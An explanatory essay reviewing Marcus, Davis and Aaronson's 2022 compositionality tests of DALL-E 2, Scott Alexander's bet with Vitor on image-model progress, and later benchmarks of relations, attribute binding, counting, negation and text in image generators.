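# Marcus, Davis and Aaronson's 2022 tests of DALL-E 2, checked against later image models

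## What did the 2022 note test, and what did it claim?

In April 2022, OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2, a model that produces images from written descriptions. That same month, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) tested it on fourteen deliberately hard descriptions for *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*. They called the visual quality stunning, but most of the pictures did not match the descriptions. The model usually drew the objects named, though it often put them in the wrong relation to each other or left out some detail.

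Marcus, Davis and Aaronson attributed much of this to trouble with compositionality, the principle that the parts of a phrase and the way they combine determine its meaning. Marcus gave the most popular example in the debate in *Horse rides astronaut*. "A horse rides an astronaut" has the same words as "an astronaut rides a horse" but describes a different picture. Attribute binding is the narrower skill of attaching each property to the right object, so that a request for a red cube and a blue ball does not produce a blue cube and a red ball. The dispute over whether neural networks could ever do such things reliably was already old in 2022.

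Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, had argued the sceptical side of that dispute since his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at the same university who wrote a book on commonsense knowledge, regularly works with Marcus on testing AI systems to find where they fail. Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists more than a dozen such tests, from Google Translate in 2016 to image models in 2025. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, works mainly on computational complexity and quantum computing.

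OpenAI had not given Marcus a DALL-E 2 account. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, he explained that Aaronson shared his, and that he and Davis stopped at fourteen prompts because they "didn't want to impose". (A prompt is the written description given to the model; the 2022 note calls it a caption.) Marcus conceded that so few tests give a pretty good hunch at best, and that any single example might not hold up.

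### How DALL-E 2 drew an image

Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) described DALL-E 2's design in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*. DALL-E 2 builds on CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model with a text encoder and an image encoder. The text encoder turns a prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers the image generator can use, and the image encoder turns a picture into one. CLIP was trained to give similar embeddings to a picture and its caption, and dissimilar ones to mismatched pairs.

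CLIP's text encoder converts the user's prompt into a text embedding. A second network, called the prior, uses the prompt and this embedding to generate an image embedding, the numbers that CLIP might assign to a picture fitting the description. A third network, the decoder, is a diffusion model. It starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by the image embedding, to produce a picture of 64 by 64 pixels. Two more networks enlarge the picture to 1,024 by 1,024.

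So most of the decoder's information about the scene comes through one list of 1,024 numbers. Such a list can preserve the words of a prompt but lose their arrangement. Suppose it were only a tally: one red, one blue, two cubes, one thing on top of another. "A red cube on top of a blue cube" and "a blue cube on top of a red cube" would then have identical tallies, and no decoder could tell them apart. CLIP's real embeddings are richer than a tally, but its training puts little pressure on them to be much richer, because registering which objects and colours are present is usually enough to match a photograph with its caption among many unrelated ones.

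OpenAI's researchers had found the problem before Marcus and his co-authors published. Ramesh and colleagues reported that DALL-E 2 bound attributes to objects less well than GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI model that works from the text without a CLIP embedding, and they used the red and blue cubes as their example. They also passed finished pictures through CLIP's image encoder and had the decoder rebuild them. The rebuilt pictures mixed up the colours of two objects or failed to keep their relative sizes. A misread prompt is unlikely to explain these errors, because the test started from pictures. They hypothesised that the CLIP embedding does not explicitly bind attributes to objects. They had kept GLIDE's direct route from text to decoder, hoping it would carry this information, but it helped little. In exchange for the weaker binding, they got more varied images, so at least part of the weakness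 came from a design choice that another system need not make.

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) provided independent evidence about CLIP, using a benchmark of 400 items. Each item has two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". The model scores how well each caption fits each picture. It earns the text score if it prefers the right caption for both pictures, the image score if it prefers the right picture for both captions, and the group score if it does both. Guessing gives 25% on the text and image scores, because each requires two correct choices between two options. It gives 16.67% on the group score, because the two correct pairings must rank as the top two of four, and there are six equally likely top pairs.

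| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| Chance | 25% | 25% | 16.67% |
| CLIP | 30.75% | 10.5% | 8% |

A model can fall below chance by favouring the same picture whichever caption it gets, because that always fails the item. CLIP had trained on 400 million captioned images, far more than most of the other models in the comparison, so a shortage of data does not obviously explain its failures. Winoground also tests more than word order. According to *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023), later work found that 19.5% of the items also require complex reasoning and that 12.5% contain unusual text. These extra difficulties will have caused some of CLIP's failures.

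### The fourteen prompts

Marcus and his co-authors ran DALL-E 2 at its default settings, which produced ten images per prompt, and judged the images themselves. They wrote the prompts to expose weaknesses they already suspected. They also ran three candidate prompts through Google's image search to see whether matching pictures were easy to find, and as a result dropped two and changed the third. The table lists shortened prompts and their verdicts on the images.

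| No. | Prompt | Fully correct, of ten | Authors' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red basketball with flowers, in front of a blue one with a similar pattern | 1 | Most images omit something |
| 2 | Red ball on a blue pyramid, behind a car that is above a toaster | 0 | None correct |
| 3 | Barefoot Lincoln touches his toes; Washington, in boots, does chin-ups | 0 | One man touches his toes; no chin-ups |
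| 4 | Supreme Court justices field against the FBI at baseball | 0 | None comes very close |
| 5 | Donkey and octopus hold a rope; a cat jumps over it | 0 | At most one relation right per image |
| 6 | Pear cut into seven pieces, arranged in a ring | 1 | Most show a ring; one has seven pieces |
| 7 | Tomato on a pumpkin on a stool, fork in the pumpkin, from above | 0 | Viewpoint right, objects missing |
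| 8 | Elephant behind a tree, trunk on one side, back legs on the other | 1 | Behind the tree in five, as specified in one |
| 9 | Man in a maple's shadow, January afternoon, New England | 0 | Tree rightly bare; man never in its shadow |
| 10 | Old man talking to his parents | 0 | No image shows two older people |
| 11 | Shop refrigerator: pints on top, quarts in the middle, gallons below | 0 | Relative sizes wrong |
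| 12 | Couple in evening wear in a downpour, no umbrellas | 6 | Two images include an umbrella |
| 13 | Paying for a quarter-sized pizza with a pizza-sized quarter | 0 | No giant coin |
| 14 | Wild turkeys in a garden, seen through a screen door | 2 or 0 | Two suggest a screen; none clearly a door |

The second prompt is the purest test of composition because the scene is so unusual that knowledge of the world doesn't help. It names four objects, two colours and three relations (ball on pyramid, pyramid behind car, car above toaster), and an image passes only if all nine details are right. None of the ten images passed. But the standard is strict, since a system that got each detail right 80% of the time, independently, would produce a fully correct picture only about 13% of the time.

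DALL-E 2 handled the layout of the pear pieces fairly well, arranging them in a ring in eight of the ten images. Only one image had the requested seven pieces, and Marcus, Davis and Aaronson doubted that those could all have come from a single pear. Another showed one pear cut into eight. DALL-E 2 did avoid a confusion they had anticipated, which was to read "pear" as the cut of a diamond. Google's image search returned diamond rings for the same words.

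The prompt for a couple caught in a downpour with no umbrella produced the best result and also the most erratic ones. All ten images in the first run showed a man and a woman in formal dress. Six were right, two included an umbrella, one seemed to be set indoors, and one left it unclear whether rain was still falling. OpenAI's rules barred Marcus, Davis and Aaronson from publishing photographic images of people who might be recognisable, so they asked again for an oil painting. Five of those images were right and the other five had umbrellas. A third attempt, whose exact wording they did not record, gave two right and eight with umbrellas. Near-identical requests succeeded between two and six times in ten, and the usual mistake was to draw the one object the prompt had excluded. A summary of the prompt that kept "umbrella" but lost the "no" in front of it would produce this error.

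Marcus, Davis and Aaronson also listed what DALL-E 2 did well. It nearly always showed every object when a prompt named only two or three, followed instructions about style and viewpoint, and generally included a requested feature somewhere in the picture, though not always on the right object. As evidence of weaknesses, they cited seven of the fourteen prompts for trouble with relations between objects, but only the pear prompt for trouble with numbers and only the couple prompt for trouble with negation.

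### One right in ten, or ten right in ten

DALL-E 2 produced at least one fully correct image for five of the fourteen prompts, but did not get all ten images right for any prompt. Marcus, Davis and Aaronson did not list the five, but their comments make clear that prompts 1, 6, 8 and 12 are among them. The fifth is most likely prompt 14, for which two images suggested a screen, although a strict judge who required a visible door would count only four prompts.

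Under best-of-ten scoring, a prompt passes if at least one of its ten images is fully correct. The per-image success rate, p, is the share of a prompt's images that are fully correct. If the images succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, and the chance of ten successes is p¹⁰.

| Per-image success rate | At least one of ten correct | All ten correct |
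|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | about 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 35% |

If the ten images for a prompt are independent, a model that gets only 10% of images right will usually pass the lenient test, which requires one correct image in ten. The strict test requires all ten to be correct, so even a model with a 90% success rate will usually fail it. The rate has to exceed 93% for a pass to be more likely than not. Marcus, Davis and Aaronson judged between nine and eleven of the 140 images in the main runs fully correct, or 6% to 8%, whereas scoring each prompt by its best image gives 36%. The independence assumption is only approximate here. They noticed that the ten images for a prompt always shared one artistic style, and the images may have shared mistakes too.

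A zero in the table is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a prompt with a true success rate of 26% would still produce ten failures in a row about one time in twenty. Nine prompts with no success among ninety images are much stronger evidence of a low success rate, but those prompts were picked for their difficulty, so we can infer little from them about how often DALL-E 2 failed on ordinary requests.

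Marcus, Davis and Aaronson reported both scores because the right measure depends on the use. A graphic artist can look through ten or a hundred candidates, so only the best one matters. Early users were already choosing this way, and *Playing with DALL·E 2*, a post by one of them, warned that the amazing pictures in circulation involved some cherry-picking. In a safety-critical application nobody can pick the good answer afterwards, so the authors wanted "a much higher standard" there.

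### Three claims of different strength

Marcus and colleagues called their conclusions tentative and wrote that compositionality "appears to be particularly problematic" for DALL-E 2. They said they could not properly assess how well the system generalised, because OpenAI had released no details of the training images. They questioned whether DALL-E 2 was a step towards general-purpose AI but made no prediction about its successors. On this reading, the note describes only one system in April 2022, so results from later models cannot refute it.

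Marcus had already made a stronger claim on his own. "Compositionality *is* the wall," he tweeted in early April, commenting on ten images of a red cube and a blue cube, none of which matched the description. *Gary Marcus*, an entry in an online index to the blog Astral Codex Ten, reproduces the tweet and his follow-up of 9 April, "No AGI without it." (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with the full range of human abilities.) He was defending an article in which he had argued that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, was hitting a wall. That September, Marcus (2022) confirmed in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?* that he had meant compositionality more than anything else, and traced the argument to a critique of neural networks that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had made some 35 years before. Because his claim is about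 a method, reliable composition from a network of the same general kind would overturn it. Better pictures from a successor would not be enough, since Marcus allowed that such systems might reach 60% on some task without ever mastering it.

The boldest claim came from Vitor, a pseudonymous reader whose comment appears in *My Bet*, a June 2022 post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Vitor thought DALL-E's mistakes showed that it lacked an internal model of the world, and wrote, "Truly solving this issue seems AI-complete to me." An AI-complete problem is as hard as building a general artificial intelligence. If Vitor was right, even a new kind of image model would keep failing until AI matched people in general. A program that composed scenes reliably but was plainly limited in other ways would prove Vitor wrong. Alexander expected a slightly better language model to fix most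 of the errors, perhaps within months, and the two agreed to bet on it.

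## How was the bet on compositionality declared won, withdrawn and settled?

The bet grew out of Alexander's attempt in May 2022 to design a twelve-part stained glass window on the virtues of rationality, using a friend's access to DALL-E 2. *A Guide To Asking Robots To Design Stained Glass Windows* reports that DALL-E 2 easily drew Charles Darwin studying finches. Less usual scenes went wrong because every object in them affected everything else. When Alexander put a moose beside the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who had owned one, Brahe began to look like Santa Claus.

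For the virtue of scholarship, he asked for a stained-glass picture of Alexandra Elbakyan, founder of the research-paper site Sci-Hub, in a library with a raven holding a key in its mouth. DALL-E 2 put a window in the library instead of drawing the scene in stained glass, and none of the ravens had a key. He reused the raven with the key in the first prompt of his bet with Vitor.

Alexander's confidence that such errors would soon disappear came from the record of language models, not from a theory of how image models work. On Astral Codex Ten, he gave a recent version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 nine prompts that its predecessor, GPT-2, had failed when Marcus tried them. By his count, it got between five and seven right. He then tried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, and scored the newer version at four and a half. Extending the pattern, he predicted that in a year or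 two OpenAI would release a DALL-E 3, much bigger but otherwise basically the same, and that it would solve all of these problems.

### The terms

Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, reprinted the terms that he and Vitor had agreed in June 2022. On 1 June 2025, they would test the best image model that either of them could get access to, and Alexander would decide which model was best. They would give it five prompts, each with a style and a scene:

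1. Stained glass: a woman in a library, a raven on her shoulder with a key in its mouth
2. Oil painting: a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat
3. Digital art: a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert
4. 3D render: an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
5. Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

The model would draw ten images for each prompt. If at least one of the ten was "correct in every particular" on three of the five prompts, Vitor would pay Alexander $100. Otherwise, Alexander would pay Vitor $100. If they disagreed about the pictures, the judge would be Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist whose writing on scaling Alexander had linked to when he explained the bet.

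Under these terms, a picture had to meet a strict standard to count as correct, but three correct pictures out of fifty could win the bet, as long as each came from a different prompt.

Marcus, Davis and Aaronson had no part in the bet, which used none of their fourteen prompts. None of the bet's five prompts involves counting objects, leaving something out or choosing a viewpoint, all of which their 2022 note tested.

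### September 2022: Imagen

DALL-E 2 failed all five prompts in June 2022 by Alexander's own scoring. Its closest attempt showed a farmer standing in front of a cathedral instead of inside it.

Three months later, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander announced that Google's Imagen had passed the cat, llama and basketball prompts. He gave two passes to Parti, another Google model, and none to Stability AI's Stable Diffusion. Parti drew a correct picture for a third prompt on its eleventh attempt, one more than the terms allowed. Google had announced Imagen in May, so Alexander thought AI had probably reached the required level before he made the bet.

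Google did not let Imagen draw people, so Alexander replaced every person in the prompts with a robot. To count a third prompt as passed, he had to accept a robot in a little hat as a farmer. He thought this was fair, because the switch to robots had made a farmer harder to draw. But he was judging a bet he stood to win, and many readers disagreed with his verdict.

Marcus also objected and suggested that Google had misled Alexander. In *Open Thread 242*, Alexander replied that a Google employee had run the prompts exactly as he asked and sent him ten images for each. He said he had published four per prompt and that the other six did not change much. He maintained that the results were "some evidence" that scaling and normal progress improve compositionality.

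Edwin Chen, who runs Surge AI, a company that supplies AI developers with human ratings and labelled data, then had his raters examine the Imagen pictures. Some saw only a picture and guessed its prompt. None of them mentioned a farmer, a cathedral or lipstick on the fox. Ten raters then judged whether the pictures matched their prompts. Nine of the ten accepted the best cat picture, but they split five to five on the best llama. The raven, fox and farmer pictures clearly failed.

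Surge AI also asked twenty raters to compare Imagen's pictures with a new set from DALL-E 2. The raters found Imagen more accurate on the raven and the llama, and slightly more accurate on the cat. They preferred DALL-E 2 on the fox and, slightly, on the farmer. So on the prompt that gave Alexander his third pass, they saw no improvement over DALL-E 2, which he had scored at zero.

Alexander withdrew his claim to have won the bet. He wrote that most people accepted one or two of the prompts, not three. He apologised to "Vitor and others" and added the claim to his public list of mistakes, but supposed the bet was still on. *Edwin Chen*, an entry in the online index to Alexander's blog, reproduces the notice.

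### January 2024: DALL-E 3 and Midjourney

Alexander's forecasting contest for 2023 included a question on whether an image model would win the bet that year to Chen's satisfaction. Forecasters leaned towards yes, but the answer was no. Alexander later gave the odds as 62%, which matches the figure in Accrue's *Manifold Creator* for Manifold, a play-money prediction market where 187 people traded on the question. On the forecasting site Metaculus, where 85 people took part, the page for *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows 90%.

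Metaculus usually did better than this. Alexander reports in *Who Predicted 2023?* that its forecasts on the contest's fifty questions would have placed it in the 99.5th percentile of contestants, compared with the 89th for Manifold. This question may have been harder than it looked because forecasters had to predict how strict Chen would be as well as how good the models would be.

Chen (2024) published the deciding test on 8 January in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*. His company collected ten images for each of five prompts from DALL-E 3 and did the same with Midjourney, a rival image generator. Five raters judged the images. None of Midjourney's fifty images passed. DALL-E 3 passed two prompts, with nine correct cat pictures and two correct farmer pictures.

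That made eleven correct images out of fifty, when three could have been enough. But DALL-E 3 never put the bell near the llama's tail or the key on the raven. It came closer with the fox. In one picture, a fox wearing red lipstick floated in front of the astronaut, who was not quite holding it. In another, the astronaut held the fox, but it was unclear whether the fox was wearing lipstick. Chen showed both pictures to workers who did not know the prompt. They described the first fox as floating, and in the second picture they saw a cherry or a tongue instead of lipstick.

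In *Open Thread 311*, Alexander passed on the verdict that the models were "not quite there". His prediction about DALL-E 3 had therefore failed. OpenAI did release DALL-E 3 within two years, and it was clearly better than DALL-E 2, but it solved only two of the five prompts. Chen still expected a win by 2025, though he doubted that such short prompts measured image understanding well.

### December 2024 to June 2025: Imagen 3 and GPT-4o

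In December 2024, a poster on the forum LessWrong tried the prompts on Imagen 3, a later Google model, with only four images per prompt. The poster counted four passes, with the raven prompt the only failure. Alexander later counted three, because he could see no lipstick on the fox. Three was enough to win, but no independent judge had confirmed the score. Alexander tried to reach Chen without success and decided to let the bet run to its deadline.

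On 1 June 2025, one of Alexander's readers helped him run the prompts through OpenAI's GPT-4o. Alexander dated its image generator to May 2025, but OpenAI had released it in March. By his scoring, it got all five prompts right on the first try. A model that got only 55% of such images right would get five in a row about one time in twenty, so GPT-4o's success rate per image on these prompts was probably above 55%, compared with 22% for DALL-E 3. Gwern, the judge named in the original terms, agreed that Alexander had won.

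### The bell and the basketball

The table shows each judge's verdict on each prompt.

| Date | Model | Judge | Raven | Cat | Llama | Fox | Farmer | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
| Later in 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI, ten raters | No | Yes | Split | No | No | 1 clear |
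| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI, five raters | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| January 2024 | Midjourney | Surge AI, five raters | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | LessWrong poster | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander and Gwern | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |

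Deciding whether a picture was "correct in every particular" still required interpretation. Imagen's best llama picture showed a round object at the animal's rear, which Alexander took for a bell on the tail. Some of the raters who rejected the picture thought the object was a globe, others were unsure whether it was attached to the llama or held by the robot, and others thought the rider looked more like a teenager than a child. Surge AI's account also changed. It called the llama prompt arguable in 2022, but in 2024 Chen wrote that none of the Imagen llamas had a bell on its tail.

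Whether the basketball counted as red was a matter of degree. Real basketballs are usually orange, and the image models tended to draw them that way. Surge AI's raters found most of Imagen's balls more orange than red. They accepted two of DALL-E 3's as red, though Chen said even those could have been more obviously red. GPT-4o's ball was also debatable, but Gwern accepted it as red because a yellow tint across the whole picture shifted how the colours looked.

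Three passes won the bet. Alexander's 2022 claim needed both the llama and the basketball pictures to pass, so it failed when the raters would not clearly accept either. The 2025 result did not depend on those two, because even a judge who rejected GPT-4o's llama and basketball would have had to accept its raven, cat and fox.

### Vitor's answer

Vitor conceded in July 2025 but was unhappy with how Alexander had behaved. In *Open Thread 390*, Alexander acknowledged that he had changed the terms slightly, claimed victory, retracted the claim and claimed victory again, all without consulting Vitor. He agreed that this was bad behaviour and apologised. Alexander had written that they both agreed to change the terms by using robots instead of people, but Vitor replied that they never had. The change mattered only for the withdrawn claim, since DALL-E 3 and later models could draw people.

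Vitor said that he had been slightly too pessimistic about progress and that he would have won a two-year bet. Nobody ran a formal test in June 2024, but the earlier results fit his claim about the two-year bet. Five months earlier, the better of the two models Chen tried had passed only two prompts. Vitor also thought the prompts had been a bit too easy and the underlying problem was still far from solved.

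Alexander's three-year forecast was right, but he was wrong to claim after three months that he had won. His original guess that a few months of research would be enough was also wrong, since GPT-4o's image generator came out almost three years after he made that guess. The win consists of five passed prompts, which had been public since 2022. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus granted that Alexander had strong grounds to say he had won the specifics of the bet, but disputed that AI had mastered compositionality. GPT-4o still made mistakes on a longer fox prompt that Alexander tried.

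## Which of the failures remain in later image models?

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the original fourteen prompts on a current model, and Davis's list of his own informal experiments does not include one. Later tests cover each kind of failure that critics reported in DALL-E 2: relations, attribute binding, number, negation, parts of objects, written text and common sense. Because these tests use different prompts and graders, they are better for identifying current failures than for measuring progress since 2022.

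### Rabbits with four ears

In autumn 2022, Marcus and Davis separately wrote prompts about unusual parts of objects, such as a rabbit with four ears or a violin with no bridge. Marcus and Davis (2024) reran 17 of these prompts in November 2024 using ChatGPT-4o, which at the time generated images with DALL-E 3. They gave it three attempts at each prompt and explained what was wrong after each failed attempt. In 2022, DALL-E 2 had succeeded on only one of the 17, a glass-topped table with wooden legs, which it got right in two of four images.

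They counted thirteen prompts that failed all three times. Davis later put the number at eleven, but his notes on the individual pictures seem to give twelve. Some verdicts were close. For example, ChatGPT's picture of a gold aeroplane with purple wings was right only if the tail stabilisers counted as wings.

Davis (2024) reports in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* that ChatGPT drew rabbits with two ears three times in a row, and the ears got longer each time. It also drew nearly the same violin three times, always with a bridge, even though it correctly wrote that the strings would now lie flat against the body. So the language model could describe the right picture but didn't get the image generator to draw it.

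By July 2025, GPT-4o had its own image generator, and Davis (2025) ran the 17 prompts again on it. GPT-4o drew the four-eared rabbit and the bridgeless violin correctly on the first try. Only four prompts still failed. Judging by his notes, these were an aeroplane with eagle's wings, a coffee cup with many holes, a bicycle with orange pedals and a bicycle with no wheels.

Only the aeroplane image clearly fails to combine parts as asked, since the plane kept its ordinary wings and gained the eagle's as well. Davis's complaints about the other three were mostly mechanical. The cup held coffee despite its holes, and one of the bicycle's pedals was out of sight. The first image of a bicycle without wheels still showed a front wheel and a broken chain, so Davis asked for an intact chain too. In his last correction, he mentioned only the chain. GPT-4o also failed three times at a new prompt for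 a bicycle with both pedals visible.

Three attempts with feedback is a lenient standard. The prompts had also been public since 2022, so they or close variants may have entered the training data. If so, success would no longer show general ability, a problem known as data contamination. However, most of the prompts still failed in November 2024, when they had already been public for two years.

### Horses on astronauts

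Marcus based his 2022 essay on Imagen's four failed attempts to draw a horse riding an astronaut. A Google scientist, Behnam Neyshabur, then got the picture by rewording the request. Marcus concluded that Imagen could draw the scene but did not understand the plain description of it.

Three years later, Marcus tried Imagen 4, then Google's newest image model, and reported in *Image generation* that all four attempts failed. Imagen 4 also mixed up properties in an arrangement of coloured blocks that the first Imagen had got wrong, though Marcus found it far better at text. He then asked ChatGPT for a tree on top of a monkey, using new wording in case OpenAI had trained its model on his famous example. ChatGPT drew the tree growing out of the monkey. Its reply acknowledged the error, but it then made the same error again.

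In April 2026, someone asked ChatGPT Images 2.0 for a horse riding an astronaut who rides a pelican that rides a bicycle. Willison (2026), a software developer who tests AI models with a pelican on a bicycle, posted the result. All three riders are in the right order, but the astronaut has toes that grip like fingers, and the model added an unrequested road sign reading "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS".

One shared picture cannot establish a success rate, and both the horse and the pelican were well-known tests by then. But as far as the prompt's writer knew, nobody had combined them before, and pictures of either test alone would not have shown the whole scene.

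### Relations tested on many people

The psychologists Conwell and Ullman ran a larger test of relations in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation* (2022). They chose 15 basic relations, such as "in", "under", "pushing" and "helping". They paired the relations at random with 12 objects and characters to make 75 short prompts, and collected 18 DALL-E 2 images for each. The 169 participants saw the 18 images for a prompt together and picked every one that matched it.

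On average, participants accepted an image 22% of the time. No relation scored above 50%. The acceptance rate for a single relation also varied greatly with the objects. It was 87% for a child touching a bowl but 11% for a monkey touching an iguana. Conwell and Ullman suspected that DALL-E 2 succeeded where its training data contained many similar pictures. For example, it could draw a spoon in a cup but not a cup on a spoon.

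In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on DALL-E 3 after rewording 25 prompts, mainly to satisfy OpenAI's content rules. DALL-E 3 did better on every relation in the comparison. For "in", "on" and "near", average agreement rose from below 40% to above 80%.

They then reversed 30 of the prompts, for example changing a tiger chasing a rabbit to a rabbit chasing a tiger. Agreement fell significantly, most of all for "in", "on" and "chasing", where word order changes the meaning, but hardly changed for "near" and "touching", where it doesn't. Most prompts that combined two relations also scored low.

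Fu and colleagues thought the reversed scenes were harder because they were rarer in the training data, but their direct evidence for this is weak. They used a language model to estimate how likely each prompt was as a sentence, and these estimates had a correlation of only 0.09 with agreement.

In a separate study, which Marcus and Davis cited in 2024, Conwell, Tawiah-Quashie and Ullman also found that DALL-E 3 had systematic trouble with relations and numbers, and in some respects with negation.

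### Colours, positions and counts

Simple attribute binding improved early. For *FineGRAIN* (2025), Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues wrote 25 to 30 prompts for each of 27 kinds of failure, gave them to five open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) and had people grade the images. Four of the five models attached colours to the right objects at least 93% of the time. Stable Diffusion XL, the oldest, did so 40% of the time. All five scored zero on prompts that asked for exact numbers of several objects, such as two red apples and three yellow bananas. Scores on spatial relations ranged from 10% to 50%.

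Closed models from Google and OpenAI are stronger. *LogicVal* (Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama, 2026) tested Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0. Each prompt asked for three to nine cubes, spheres and cylinders and set conditions on them, such as "Every cube object has a sphere object behind it." Two of the researchers marked the objects in each picture without seeing the prompt, and a program checked the marked scene against the conditions. A picture also had to contain the right number of objects to pass.

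| Conditions in the prompt | Gemini-3-Pro-Image | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 85% | 58% |
| Three | 48% | 20% |
| Six | 20% | 0% |

Gemini-3-Pro-Image met 91% to 98% of conditions that concerned only the properties of individual objects, and GPT-Image-2 met 72% to 75%. Counting caused much of the difference between the two models. When Abraham and colleagues ignored the total number of objects, GPT-Image-2's score on single conditions rose from 58% to 83%, while Gemini-3-Pro-Image's rose only from 85% to 89%. They ran GPT-Image-2 at its low-quality setting to save money, so it may score higher at other settings.

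GPT-Image-2 and Gemini-3-Pro-Image both did worst when an object's properties depended on its relation to other objects, as in "Only objects that are red can be to the right of any object." In a row of objects, this means that all but the leftmost must be red. GPT-Image-2 failed all five prompts of this type and Gemini-3-Pro-Image passed one. Five images are too few to estimate a failure rate precisely. The sentence also takes some thought to understand, so these failures may come as much from reasoning as from drawing.

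If Gemini-3-Pro-Image met each condition independently 85% of the time, it would satisfy three at once in 61% of pictures and six in 37%. It actually did so in 48% and 20%. Combining conditions therefore seems to add some difficulty beyond that of the separate conditions, although Abraham and colleagues used only 25 prompts for each of these two results.

These scenes follow strict logical rules that few users would write. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) give an example closer to the 2022 prompts in *GenOlympiad*. They were collecting prompts that the best image models get wrong, and rejected this one as too easy for GPT-Image-2. It describes a still life with eight relations between objects, including a red cup to the left of a blue book, a green ball above a yellow box and a pink eraser inside a white bowl. They recorded GPT-Image-2's picture as correct and one from ByteDance's Seedream as wrong.

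The prompt specifies exactly eight objects but names ten, so no picture could match it exactly, and the verdict presumably concerns the colours and relations. Even so, it has more than twice as many objects and relations as the 2022 prompt about a ball, a pyramid, a car and a toaster, which DALL-E 2 failed all ten times.

Larger numbers still cause trouble. Hu and colleagues asked for exactly 37 red sweets scattered on a table, and both GPT-Image-2 and Seedream failed.

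### "A non-red cup"

In open-weight models, negation has improved least. *NEGT2IBENCH* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) used 4,800 prompts containing up to two statements that must hold and up to two that must not, such as "a non-red cup". To pass, a picture had to show every named object, so a model could not succeed by leaving out the cup. Each of eleven set-ups of open-weight models generated four images per prompt, 211,200 in all, and software graded them. On a sample of 600, the software agreed with the majority of human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

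About 75% of the images were wrong. Two of the eleven set-ups used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model, but leaving them out lowers the figure only to 73%. The figure doesn't measure negation alone, because a quarter of the prompts contain no negation and many combine several statements.

Prompts with a single statement isolate the effect of negation better, and on these the newer models improved greatly only when the statement was positive. Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew 36% of images correctly for positive statements, and the nine newer set-ups averaged 65%. When the statement was negated, so that the model had to leave something out, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 44% and the newer set-ups averaged 42%.

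Luck explains part of this, because a weak model that ignores the word "non-red" and gives the cup some arbitrary colour will usually pass, while a model that reliably responds to "red" will fail. Across all the set-ups, accuracy on colour fell from 85% for positive statements to 31% for negated ones. The most common error overall was to draw what the prompt had ruled out, as DALL-E 2 did with the umbrellas in 2022.

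Elfatairy and colleagues did not test the closed models from Google and OpenAI. Abraham and colleagues provide the closest evidence on those models, because their conditions on individual objects include many negated ones, such as "No object is sphere." Gemini-3-Pro-Image scored 91% to 98% on these groups of conditions, so a general failure with negation is unlikely. It passed only 40% to 60% of the conditions that combined a count with a negated relation. For GPT-Image-2, negation made some kinds of condition harder and others easier.

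### Written text and common sense

Marcus and Davis recalled that text in DALL-E 2's images was usually misspelled and often gibberish. Short text is now much better, as the unrequested road sign shows. Among the open-weight models that Hayes and colleagues tested, the best wrote three-token phrases correctly 92% of the time (a token is a word or part of a word), but none got a 50-token passage right.

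The best evidence on how the newest models handle text and common sense comes from the *GenOlympiad* collection. Its 801 prompts cover nine kinds of difficulty, including text, quantity, physical consistency and world knowledge. Hu and colleagues kept a prompt only if five strong image models did badly on it on average, so the scores measure performance on the hardest requests, not in ordinary use. Under strict scoring, a picture passed only if it met every requirement.

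Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image, also called Nano Banana Pro, scored highest among the image models, at 24%. GPT-Image-2.5, the newest OpenAI image model in the comparison, scored 15%. Three earlier OpenAI models scored 10%, 6% and 5%. The one that scored 5% was the GPT-4o generator that won Alexander's bet.

Text was the strongest category for both leading models, at 42% for Gemini-3-Pro-Image and 30% for GPT-Image-2.5. They scored 13% and 8% on physical consistency, and 11% and 7% on knowledge of the world. In one typical failure, a compass needle that should have pointed at the setting sun did not. But GPT-Image-2 passed some demanding tests of physical sense that Hu and colleagues rejected as too easy. It correctly showed where three meshing gears would stop after one made a full turn, and it reversed the order of objects in a mirror.

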